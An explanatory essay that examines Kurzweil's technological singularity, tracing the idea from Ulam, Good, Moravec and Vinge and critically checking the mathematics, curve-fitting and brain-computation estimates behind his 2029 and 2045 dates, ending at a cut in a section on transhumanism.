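# Kurzweil's technological singularity, and how far to expect and prepare for machines more intelligent than people

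## What is meant by the singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence advances technology too fast for unaided people to follow. Most writers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring it about, though some look to enhanced human brains instead. They disagree about its date and even about what the word means. Two related terms are easier to define. Human-level AI is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work a person can do. Superintelligence is an intelligence far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. A program that beats every chess grandmaster but can do nothing else meets neither definition.

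The American inventor Ray Kurzweil is the idea's best-known advocate. In the 1970s his company produced the first software that could recognise text in any ordinary typeface, which he used in a reading machine for blind people. He later developed speech recognition systems and music synthesisers, and joined Google in 2012. In his books on the future of AI, from *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) to *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he has settled on 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described the singularity as a coming period of technological change so rapid and deep that it would irreversibly transform human life. *The Singularity Is Nearer* emphasises a merger with AI, and uses the word for the event in which people connect their brains to AI and gain millions of times the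 computing power that biology gave them.

Stewart Brand founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, an American counterculture guide to tools and books for self-reliant living, and later co-founded the Long Now Foundation, which encourages people to think in centuries. In *The Singularity*, Brand (1999) called the prospect of a singularity frightening and proposed to warn of it early and "begin to build in correctives", meaning safeguards put in place beforehand.

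### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a long obituary of the mathematician and computing pioneer, who was Ulam's friend. Ulam recalled a conversation about how accelerating technology seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people know them. He paraphrased the remark in one sentence and did not mention thinking machines. The sentence before it concerns von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in science. Kurzweil takes the remark as an observation that progress is exponential, but Ulam's wording would fit any growth that keeps speeding up.

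I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, brought thinking machines into the discussion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) held that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". His central argument was that a machine far surpassing every person at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would thus be the last invention people needed to make. Good thought it more likely than not that they would build it before the end of the twentieth century.

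Good had an argument but no way of calculating a date. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec proposed estimating how much computing the human brain does, then extending the historical curve of computer hardware until it reaches that figure. He expected supercomputers to have human-level intelligence by 2010. Ten years after the book, he moved human-level AI to 2040, with machines far beyond it by 2050. The method does not show whether anyone will know how to program the hardware once it exists, and the estimate of the brain's power was also in dispute. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a 1992 workshop where most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another suspected that single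 neurons do far more computing than generally believed, and that the hardware might therefore be short by a factor of ten billion.

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), who joined these strands and gave the idea its name, taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He published a short piece about it in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, and in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* he calls that piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry gives no earlier use of the word in this sense. Vinge wrote in *Omni* that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a point that nobody can see into, just as nobody can see into the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. This mattered to him as a novelist, because he thought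 a story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold technology back enough for the author to imagine the world.

In the 1993 paper, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge turned the image into a forecast. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer that becomes superhumanly intelligent, a large computer network that does so together with its users, an interface so close that its user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on hardware, which had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades, so he expected the event within thirty years. Because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for the previous thirty years, Vinge said more specifically that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Good's date passed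 in 2000 and Moravec's original one in 2010, but Vinge's range has four years left.

Vinge used a comparison with evolution to argue that change would then come quickly. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try out possibilities in their heads. Machines that ran such trials faster still would outpace people in a similar way. Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. If the brain turned out to be vastly more powerful than the standard estimates, hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work that further progress required. The world would then have very powerful computers, but they would never "wake up".

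Vinge distinguished his idea from those of von Neumann and Good. He thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered the creation of something smarter than humans essential. He quoted Good with approval but complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be anyone's tool. Good's famous sentence about the last invention ends with the proviso that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge included this proviso, but Kurzweil omitted it when he used the same passage as an epigraph in 2005.

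### Exponential growth and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every unit of time, so its doubling time stays constant. Kurzweil illustrates this with a lake owner who watches for lily pads but goes on holiday because they cover less than one per cent of the water. After seven doublings, a 128-fold increase, the pads have covered the lake and killed his fish.

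In this example, the lake has room for 1,000 pads and starts with one. The number of pads doubles every week as long as there is space. The table compares three kinds of growth from that starting point.

| Week | One pad added each week | Doubling without limit | S-curve with a limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 16 | 32,768 | 970 |
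| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 | 999 |

The last column follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a limit. (The formula is the standard logistic one, 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2⁻ᵗ), where t is the number of weeks.) At week five the unlimited curve gives 32 pads and the limited one 31, so nobody counting pads could tell which curve the lake was on. By week fifteen the two differ by a factor of more than thirty. Extending any technological trend involves the same difficulty. Kurzweil's story ends with a full lake, where exponential growth has to stop. He accepts that each technology meets such a limit, but argues that a new technology then takes over.

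He also claims that some technologies grow double exponentially, meaning that the growth rate itself rises exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking.

### Where the borrowed physics fails

Mathematicians call a point a singularity when a function has no defined value there. The usual example is 1/x, which equals 10 when x is 0.1 and 1,000 when x is 0.001. It grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and is undefined at zero. Physicists borrowed the word for the centre of a black hole. Brand explains that a dying star above a certain mass collapses until even light cannot escape its gravity. The event horizon is the region where light disappears into the hole, and the singularity lies at the centre. Brand quotes Stephen Hawking as saying that at the singularity "our ability to predict the future would break down".

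Growth over time can have a true mathematical singularity, but only if it is faster than exponential in a particular way. Suppose a quantity takes eight years to double, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into sixteen years, and the quantity exceeds any given finite number before those years are up. Exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time, never does this. Neither does double exponential growth, which is much faster but still has a finite value on every date.

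Kurzweil's curves are of these finite kinds. In the epilogue of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) writes that the singularity "does not achieve infinite levels" of computation or anything else, and he puts the capacity of the entire universe at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. When the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticised the book's use of exponential growth, Kurzweil (2006) conceded in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere along its length and that the singularity is not a discrete event.

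The concession weakens his book's account of the "knee of the curve", the stage at which a trend becomes noticeable and then explosive, because an exponential has no knee. Where the curve seems to bend depends on the scale of the chart. On a chart tall enough for 1,000 lily pads, the doubling curve in the table seems to turn upward at about week seven. On one tall enough for a million, it seems to turn at about week seventeen. Kurzweil answers that the threshold lies in the consequences. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, went from 10,000 connected computers to 20,000 and then 40,000, only a few thousand scientists noticed. Growth from 10 million to 20 million and then 40 million looks identical on a logarithmic chart, but it changed daily life. That is a reasonable reply, but it makes the singularity a matter of judgement about how much change counts as transformative, rather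 than a matter of mathematics.

The event horizon is the only part of the physics analogy that remains. Kurzweil says he always intended this metaphor. In his view, seeing past the singularity is difficult but not impossible, just as physicists can reason about the inside of a black hole without observing it. The comparison makes forecasts about the singularity seem better founded than they are, because physicists rely on a theory of gravity that they have tested in many other settings, and nobody has a comparable theory of minds greater than human. The comparison is also inexact because an outside observer can't see past a black hole's horizon, however intelligent they become, whereas Kurzweil expects people to enhance their own minds quickly enough to keep up. He therefore sees a break in history only for people who remain unenhanced.

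### Three claims under one name

By the 2000s, people were using "singularity" to mean several things. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted these uses into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

The school of accelerating change holds that people expect about as much change in the future as they have already lived through, but should expect more because technological advances speed up further advances. Its stronger claim is that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so a forecaster can say fairly precisely when machines will reach a given threshold. Yudkowsky places Kurzweil in this school.

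Vinge represents the event horizon school, whose core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind from anything before it. The strong version holds that this future is absolutely unpredictable, by analogy with chess. A person would have to play as well as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, to know where it would move next. But a spectator who could not guess a single move could still have predicted that the machine would beat a weak amateur, and such coarser predictions may be the ones that matter.

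Yudkowsky names Good and himself as proponents of the intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. This is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems that then improve their successors. The strong claim, by analogy with nuclear chain reactions, is that if each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, improvements will keep multiplying and produce superintelligence before they reach a physical limit. The claim does not require growth to follow a smooth exponential.

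Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to get a figure for 2099. This forecaster is predicting what the event horizon school calls unpredictable. He also assumes that progress will keep to its old pace after the researchers have become machines that think at the speed of electronics, an assumption the intelligence explosion school rejects. The example fits Kurzweil closely, since he gives a figure of 10⁶⁰ calculations per second for 2099.

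Vinge and Kurzweil fit these schools less neatly than their strongest statements do. Vinge based his dates on the trend in computer hardware, but took the idea of a runaway increase in intelligence from Good. Kurzweil also expects the feedback loop Good described, with machine intelligence redesigning its own hardware and software in "a rapidly accelerating iterative process", but he treats it as the continuation of a trend already under way. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether the loop would bend that trend sharply upward, and using the word "singularity" for both views obscures this. In July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk declared that the singularity had arrived. Their claim is ambiguous in the same way, since it could be true of accelerating change without being true of an intelligence explosion.

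How to act on Brand's proposal depends on which meaning of the singularity is used. If progress is smooth and its timing can be predicted, people can add safeguards as the need for them becomes visible. If there is a sudden jump, the safeguards must already work when it begins. And if the future beyond superhuman intelligence were unpredictable in Yudkowsky's strong sense, nobody would have grounds for preferring one safeguard to another, so anyone who proposes correctives has already rejected that claim.

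## Kurzweil's argument from accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. It holds that evolutionary processes, including technology, progress exponentially because each stage supplies tools for the next. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) explains the law and its mathematics at length, and he built *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) around it. His argument from the law to the singularity has seven steps, some much better supported than others.

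1. Every stage of an evolutionary process produces tools that speed up the next stage. Kurzweil has observed this in particular cases, such as computers that help engineers design computers. He assumes that biology and technology form one process with one exponential pace.
2. Each paradigm, meaning one method of solving a problem, follows an S-curve, and a new paradigm takes over when the old one nears its limit. For computing in the twentieth century this is an observation. For later decades it is an extrapolation.
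3. A thousand dollars' worth of hardware will match one human brain in about 2023 and all human brains together in about 2049. Both dates extrapolate a curve that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines, and both rest on an assumption about how much computing a brain does.
4. Researchers will learn the software of intelligence by scanning and modelling the brain. Kurzweil extrapolates from the few brain regions that scientists had already modelled, and assumes that understanding will keep pace with scanning.
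5. A machine with human-level intelligence will immediately have some advantages over people, because computers are fast, remember exactly and can copy what they have learned. This is an observation about existing computers, and an assumption about machines with the full range of human abilities.
6. Such machines will redesign themselves in ever shorter cycles. When Kurzweil wrote, this was an assumption.
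7. People will merge with the machines and so keep up with them. This is an assumption about future technology and about what people will choose to do with it.

The world could still change even if only part of Kurzweil's argument is right. Cheap hardware could arrive without the software to make it intelligent, as in the failed singularity that Vinge described, or machines could improve themselves without people merging with them.

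### Feedback and "twenty thousand years of progress"

Engineers drew the circuits of the first computers on paper and assembled the machines by hand. Their successors used computers to work out many of the details. Kurzweil finds the same feedback in biology. DNA provided a record of evolution's experiments, and once the basic animal body plans existed, organs such as the brain could develop more quickly. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the major changes of the Cambrian period took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands.

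In Kurzweil's account, "order" grows exponentially. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a collection of essays for the fifteenth anniversary of his book, defines order as information that fits a purpose. The purpose is survival for an organism and profit for a program that trades shares. A longer recording of radiation from space contains more data but no more order. The definition is sensible, but it provides no unit for comparing an eye with a printing press, so nobody can check directly whether order grows exponentially. Kurzweil relies instead on the time between major innovations and on the price of computing.

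Kurzweil estimates from the intervals between innovations that the rate of progress doubles every decade. A Nobel prizewinner on a panel with him once dismissed fears about self-replicating nanotechnology, meaning molecule-sized machines that copy themselves, because it was a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that the work would take a hundred years at the pace of the time, but replied that it would take only twenty-five because the pace doubles every decade. He also concluded that progress in the twenty-first century would equal roughly twenty thousand years of progress at the rate in 2000.

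That figure comes from a shortcut. If the rate of progress is 1 in 2000 and doubles every decade, it reaches 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. The shortcut applies each decade's final rate to the whole decade, so the first decade yields 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. This overstates the total because the rate climbs throughout each decade. Integrating 2^(t/10) from 0 to 100 gives (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,800 years. The shortcut also reproduces two of Kurzweil's other figures, the century of progress in twenty-five years and the twenty years of progress that his 2005 book credits to the whole twentieth century.

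| Period | Years of progress at each decade's final rate | Years of progress with continuous growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 to 2000 | 20 | 14 |
| 2000 to 2025 | 100 | 67 |
| 2000 to 2100 | 20,460 | 14,800 |

With continuous growth, the panelist's hundred years of work would take about thirty calendar years instead of twenty-five. The shortcut does not affect the comparison between centuries, since by either method the twenty-first century has about a thousand times the progress of the twentieth. Both columns depend much more on the claim that the rate of progress doubles every ten years, which depends on which innovations count as milestones.

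### How new paradigms replace exhausted ones

Kurzweil uses the history of computing to argue that growth can continue after any single technology reaches its limits. He described Moore's law as an S-curve and expected it to end by 2019 at the latest, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide. But he regards Moore's law, which covers integrated circuits, as the fifth paradigm in computing. The first four were electromechanical calculators and machines built from relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each new paradigm took over when the previous one could improve no further.

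He also explains why the successor tends to be ready in time. As a technology matures and improves more slowly, investors put more money into alternatives, and by then one of these usually has a market of its own. During the 1950s engineers made computing cheaper by shrinking vacuum tubes. By about 1960 they could not make the tubes any smaller and still hold the vacuum, but transistors were already selling well in portable radios. Chips are flat but the brain is three-dimensional, so Kurzweil proposed three-dimensional circuits for the sixth paradigm. He favoured carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms that laboratories had already used in working circuits.

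A series of S-curves adds up to an exponential only if successive paradigms keep up the same average rate of improvement. Suppose each paradigm improves performance a thousandfold over twenty years and then levels off. If every successor does the same and starts on time, performance keeps rising a thousandfold every twenty years. If the successors manage a thousandfold, then a hundredfold, then tenfold, the series levels off too. If a successor is late, performance plateaus until it arrives. Kurzweil based his argument on four changeovers, all in one industry. They show that the pattern is possible and has lasted for a century, which is some evidence for his argument, but having several candidates for the sixth paradigm does not mean that any of them will arrive on schedule.

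Kurzweil's deeper answer is that the two resources behind an evolutionary process are "relatively unbounded". One is the growing order of the process itself, which keeps supplying better tools. The other is the variety of the surroundings, which supplies new options. In biology these come from mutations and changing environments, and in technology from human ingenuity and changing markets. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computing, but calculates that this limit will not matter until after the twenty-first century. He does not count money as one of the two resources, although it plays a large part elsewhere in his argument. As computing becomes more useful, people spend more on improving it, and he holds that this second feedback makes the growth rate increase. Spending on computers can't outgrow the rest of the economy forever, so this feedback has a nearer limit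 than the physical one.

### The equations

Kurzweil's mathematical model has two main quantities. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He makes two assumptions:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

In words, computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. The letters c₁ and c₂ stand for constants. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = kW, where k is c₁ times c₂. Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to itself, like money at compound interest, and the solution is an ordinary exponential:

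W = W₀e^(kt)

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. Since V is proportional to W, computing power grows exponentially too.

This was not enough for Kurzweil, because his data showed the doubling time itself shrinking. He therefore added spending on computation, N, which he assumed to grow exponentially as e^(at). Knowledge now grows in proportion to spending multiplied by computing power:

dW/dt = ke^(at)W

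where k now also absorbs the initial level of spending. Dividing both sides by W shows that the growth rate is ke^(at), which rises exponentially. Adding up that rate from time 0 to time t gives the correct solution:

W = W₀ exp[(k/a)(e^(at) − 1)]

This is a double exponential. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil printed a different solution, in which a constant raised to a multiple of t is raised again to a multiple of t. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so his formula reduces to an exponential of t². It grows faster than an ordinary exponential but much more slowly than a double one, because its growth rate rises only linearly. The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), has a true double exponential at the same point. The error was in the essay's algebra and did not affect the curve he fitted to his data.

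A harder problem is that the model and the curve give different numbers. On the curve, the growth rate of computing power rose 3.4-fold between 1900 and 2000. In the model, that rate is proportional to spending, so spending on computation should also have risen only 3.4-fold over the century, or about 1.2 per cent a year. Yet Kurzweil describes an industry that went from a handful of projects in the 1940s to yearly revenues of more than a trillion dollars. The model can explain why a curve might bend upwards, but if knowledge grew in proportion to spending, growth in computing power should have accelerated far more than it did.

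The result also depends heavily on how knowledge turns into computing power. Kurzweil calls his first equation conservative because separate innovations tend to multiply each other's effects instead of adding to them. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Hans Moravec modeled this by assuming that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power by a fixed factor, so that V = e^W, where V is computing power and W is knowledge. If people work at a steady pace without help from computers, W grows steadily and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce all the new knowledge, the solution becomes V = −1/t, with time running from negative values up to zero. Computing power then rises slowly for a long time, looks roughly exponential for a while and becomes infinite at time zero.

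In a follow-up, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec examined growth at a rate proportional to a power of the present level, x. A power of 1 gives an exponential. Any power above 1 gives a true mathematical singularity, though possibly a very distant one. Growth at a rate proportional to x(1 + log x) falls between these cases and gives a double exponential, which never becomes infinite.

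Kurzweil discusses the same alternatives in his appendix. He rejects the equations that lead to infinity because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of apparently finite matter and energy. He then derives the double exponential a second way, by adding a term for the value of networks, which he assumes grows as n log n for n users. Physical limits give good reason to expect that nothing becomes infinite, but they do not show which equation describes growth before those limits apply. All these equations leave out the possibility that discoveries become harder as knowledge accumulates, which is the basis of the main theoretical objection to Kurzweil.

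### The fitted curve

For data, Kurzweil took 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and plotted how many calculations per second each provided for 1,000 dollars, after inflation. On a logarithmic chart an exponential forms a straight line, but his points curved upwards. Price-performance had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He fitted this formula to the points:

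calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The fraction 20.40/6.00 is 3.4. For 1900, the exponent on this fraction is zero, so the bracket equals 1 and the formula gives 10^(6 − 11), or 10⁻⁵. This means a thousand dollars bought one calculation every 28 hours. For 2000, the formula gives 10^(20.4 − 11), or 10^9.4. For 2023, 3.4 raised to the power 1.23 is 4.505, and multiplying by 6 gives 27.03, so the formula gives 10^(27.03 − 11), or 10^16.03. The last column of the table follows from the slope of the curve in each year.

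| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8.3 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 7.9 months |

Extending the curve means assuming that computers will keep improving and that the improvement will keep speeding up. Much of the forecast depends on the second assumption. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value of about 14 months, $1,000 would buy roughly 10²² calculations per second in 2049, about one ten-thousandth of the figure in the table.

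Kurzweil also adjusted his figures for 2000 and later by assuming that computers would increasingly do the kind of calculation used in neural networks, which are programs made of many simple linked units loosely modelled on brain cells. He estimated that these calculations were at least a hundred times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. By his estimate, a factor of a hundred amounted to about six years of progress.

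### How much computing a brain does

To predict when hardware would match the human brain, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The fitted curve reaches that level in late 2023. For humanity as a whole, he multiplied by ten billion people and got 2 × 10²⁶ calculations per second, which the curve reaches in about 2049.

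All three numbers are round averages, and the method assumes that one signal across one connection equals one calculation. In the 2005 appendix, Kurzweil estimated that reproducing what each region of the brain does would take about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and that simulating the important details of every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹. He used the lower figure for his dates. His evidence for it included a program by the engineer Lloyd Watts that imitates part of the human hearing system, because such simulations need about a thousand times less computing than the neurons they replace could theoretically perform.

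Kurzweil argues that errors of this size hardly matter. On his curve, if the brain were a thousand times more powerful than he supposed, human-level hardware would arrive about nine years later. The delay would be 17 years for a factor of a million and 24 for a factor of a billion. His arithmetic is right, and it is a fair reply to people who reject the whole forecast because nobody knows the brain's exact capacity. But the delays are short only because his curve assumes that the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the doubling time stayed at sixteen months, a thousandfold error would delay the hardware by 13 years and a billionfold error by 40.

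### Learning the software from the brain

Kurzweil says that hardware is necessary but not sufficient. A computer with a brain's capacity but no suitable program would just be an extremely fast calculator. In 2001 he mentioned that one could train large neural networks and let them read the world's literature, but he found copying the brain's design the most compelling route.

The work would begin with scanning the brain. Researchers could freeze the brain of someone who had just died, cut it into very thin slices and record every neuron and connection. Scanners outside the skull were also improving with each generation. For the finest detail, Kurzweil expected billions of robots the size of blood cells to travel through the brain's capillaries and scan it from inside. He thought the technology for this would be ready around 2030. Scientists would then work out what each region does, write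 a program that does the same, and improve on it.

He had some evidence that this could work. Watts's program could locate and identify sounds in real time, with many of the abilities of human hearing. In San Diego, researchers connected artificial neurons to living neurons from spiny lobsters, and the mixed network settled into the same kind of stable pattern as a wholly biological one. By 2005 Kurzweil counted models of about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and he expected a detailed understanding of all of them within two decades.

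These results make it plausible that electronics can do what neurons do, but they are much weaker evidence for the timetable. Hearing begins with a known physical input and passes through brain regions whose functions scientists can identify, whereas nobody had a comparable account of the regions people use to plan or understand a joke. Kurzweil's dates are also hard to reconcile, because in the book he expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, some years before the robots he had called the most practical way of capturing every important detail of the brain.

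Kurzweil answers doubts about the brain's complexity by pointing to the genome. A full description of an adult brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes, but the genome that guides its growth has only about a billion. Without its repetitions, he estimated, about a hundred million remain, roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time. The brain's initial design must therefore be far simpler than the finished organ, which gets most of its detail from chance and experience. This shows that nobody needs to specify every connection by hand, but it does not show that the design is easy to find. A short set of instructions can take a very long time to work out, and a genome works inside a cell that already has the machinery to read it.

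Kurzweil points to other exponential trends to show that understanding of the brain will arrive on time. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts of AI, sets out this part of his book's reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). He argues that the resolution of brain scans doubles every year, that the databases of scans and models double about every year, and that working models follow soon after the data. AI Impacts notes that he does not compare this progress with that of hardware or measure how many years it needs. Twice as much data does not necessarily bring twice as much understanding. AI Impacts considers the speed of progress in understanding the brain the main point on which other commentators disagree with him.

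### From human-level machines to self-improvement

Kurzweil expects machines to pass human level almost as soon as they reach it, partly because one machine can copy what another has learned. In his best example, his own team spent years training one computer to recognise continuous speech, playing it thousands of hours of recordings and correcting its errors. Anyone could then load the result onto a personal computer in seconds. A person who has learned French cannot pass it on this way. Computers also recall billions of facts exactly, and their signals travel at close to the speed of light, about three million times faster than signals in the brain.

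AI Impacts objects that having some advantages does not make a machine better overall. This objection applies to a machine that only just matches people at some tasks and falls short at others. It is weaker against a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work, because that machine could do everything a person can and would have the advantages as well. It could also copy its skills to as many other machines as the hardware allowed.

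Such machines could then start the feedback loop that Good described. Kurzweil argues that human minds will no longer set the pace of progress by the time it becomes too fast for them, so it need not slow at that point, as some people say it must. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, for whom one year would be like a millennium. They would use the time to make themselves even more intelligent. When they were thinking a million times faster, an hour would bring a century of progress.

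Both figures are based only on the speed of thought. A million hours is about 114 years, so they include no gain from greater intelligence, and in that respect Kurzweil is being cautious. But he also assumes that progress consists entirely of thinking. Factories and experiments would have to speed up by the same factor, and faster thought alone would not achieve that.

### How he reaches 2029 and 2045

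In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil first predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, proposed by Alan Turing in 1950, judges hold text conversations with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if they cannot tell which is which. In his 2005 book, he predicted that supercomputers would have enough power to imitate a human brain by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2020. Good software models would follow by the mid-2020s, and a machine would pass the test by the end of that decade.

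Kurzweil's date for a machine passing the Turing test depends on his estimate for software, because on his hardware curve the hardware is ready years earlier. The software estimate is the part of his argument least supported by measurement. In his 2024 book, he points out that a machine able to pass would have to hide some of its abilities, since instant answers to hard mathematical problems would give it away. He expects that by the time a machine can pass, it will be far better than the best people in most fields.

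For 2045 he used a calculation about the total amount of computing. AI Impacts reconstructs it from the 2005 book as follows:

1. By 2030 the world will spend at least 10¹² dollars a year on computation, enough to buy a billion units at 1,000 dollars each.
2. In the early 2030s each unit will perform about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, so the hardware from a single year will perform at least 10²⁶. That equals all living human brains, at 10¹⁶ for each of ten billion people.
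3. Kurzweil does not place the singularity there, because he thinks human intelligence will not yet have expanded profoundly enough.
4. By the mid-2040s each unit will perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, so a year's new hardware will perform 10³⁵, a billion times as much as all human brains.

In a question-and-answer text about the book, Kurzweil confirms that he sets the singularity in 2045, by the criterion that the nonbiological intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today.

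AI Impacts questions why the threshold should be a billion. Kurzweil expected that in the early 2030s, the new machines built each year would equal the whole of humanity. That would surely be profoundly disruptive already, so a billion looks more like an upper bound than a prediction. The group also notes that Kurzweil counts the hardware produced in a year when he should count all the hardware in use, though the two would be similar if hardware lasts only a few years.

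His own curve does not quite support the calculation either. It gives 2.4 × 10²⁴ calculations per second for 1,000 dollars in 2045, about a fortieth of the 10²⁶ he needs, and reaches 10²⁶ only in late 2048. To get from 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s, price-performance would have to double every five or six months, but the curve's doubling time is still about eight months in 2045. A difference of four years is small in a forecast of this length, but the date looks more precise than it is, because it combines a rough extrapolation with a threshold Kurzweil chose by judgement.

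### What the 2024 book changed

*The Singularity Is Nearer* keeps both dates but changes much of the reasoning behind them. In 2001 Kurzweil stressed that his points did not form a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The 2024 book opens with a chart of price-performance from 1939 to 2023 and describes the trend as a roughly straight line, meaning ordinary exponential growth. He now gives the doubling time as about sixteen months, whereas the 2005 book put it at about a year and falling. He reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as when the earlier book came out, but the fitted curve had predicted an increase of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023.

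The slower rate matters even more for the years ahead. If price-performance doubled every sixteen months, it would rise about 93,000-fold between 2023 and 2045, compared with about 220 million-fold on the old curve. The original calculation for 2045 therefore no longer holds unless spending on computers grows enormously to make up the difference.

Kurzweil's 2005 criterion for 2045 was a billion times all human intelligence, or a billion-fold for each person. He now uses the date for a millions-fold gain in computing power from merging with AI, a process he expects to begin in the 2030s. The date has stayed the same while the amount of computing attached to it has fallen, although the two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first counts the machines built in a year and the second counts what people add to their own minds.

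He has also changed his account of where the software comes from. He now credits deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large numbers of examples, strengthening the links that lead to right answers and weakening those that lead to wrong ones. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt told him in 1964 that adding layers would overcome the weaknesses of the simple networks of the time, but died in 1971 without testing the idea. Networks with many layers became practical only in the 2010s, when computing was cheap enough and there were enough examples to train them. Kurzweil still compares these networks with the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in higher thought, although building them didn't require scanning a brain.

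Engineers can train a network without understanding how a brain works, or even how the network reaches its answers, which removes the weakest part of Kurzweil's timetable. It also supports his older claim that cheap hardware helps to produce the software. But the brain's capacity was a natural target for people who meant to copy it, and a network that learns by a different method may need much more or much less computing. The year in which $1,000 buys a brain's worth of hardware is therefore no longer much of a guide to when machines will think as well as people.

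## What transhumanists took from Kurzweil

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. It is older than Kurzweil's books, and its supporters had already discussed most of what he promises. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in a 1957 essay, which argued that humanity could transcend itself as a whole species and that this belief needed a name. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes the passage, though he dates it to 1927, and traces transhumanists' specific hopes to other writers. J. D. Bernal speculated about bionic implants in 1929. Robert Ettinger proposed cryonics, freezing the dead until medicine could revive them, in 1962. In 1986 Eric Drexler, a researcher at MIT, argued that molecule-sized machines would one day build almost anything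 and cure ageing. Two years later Moravec's *Mind Children* described mind uploading, copying the pattern of a brain into a computer so that the mind runs there.

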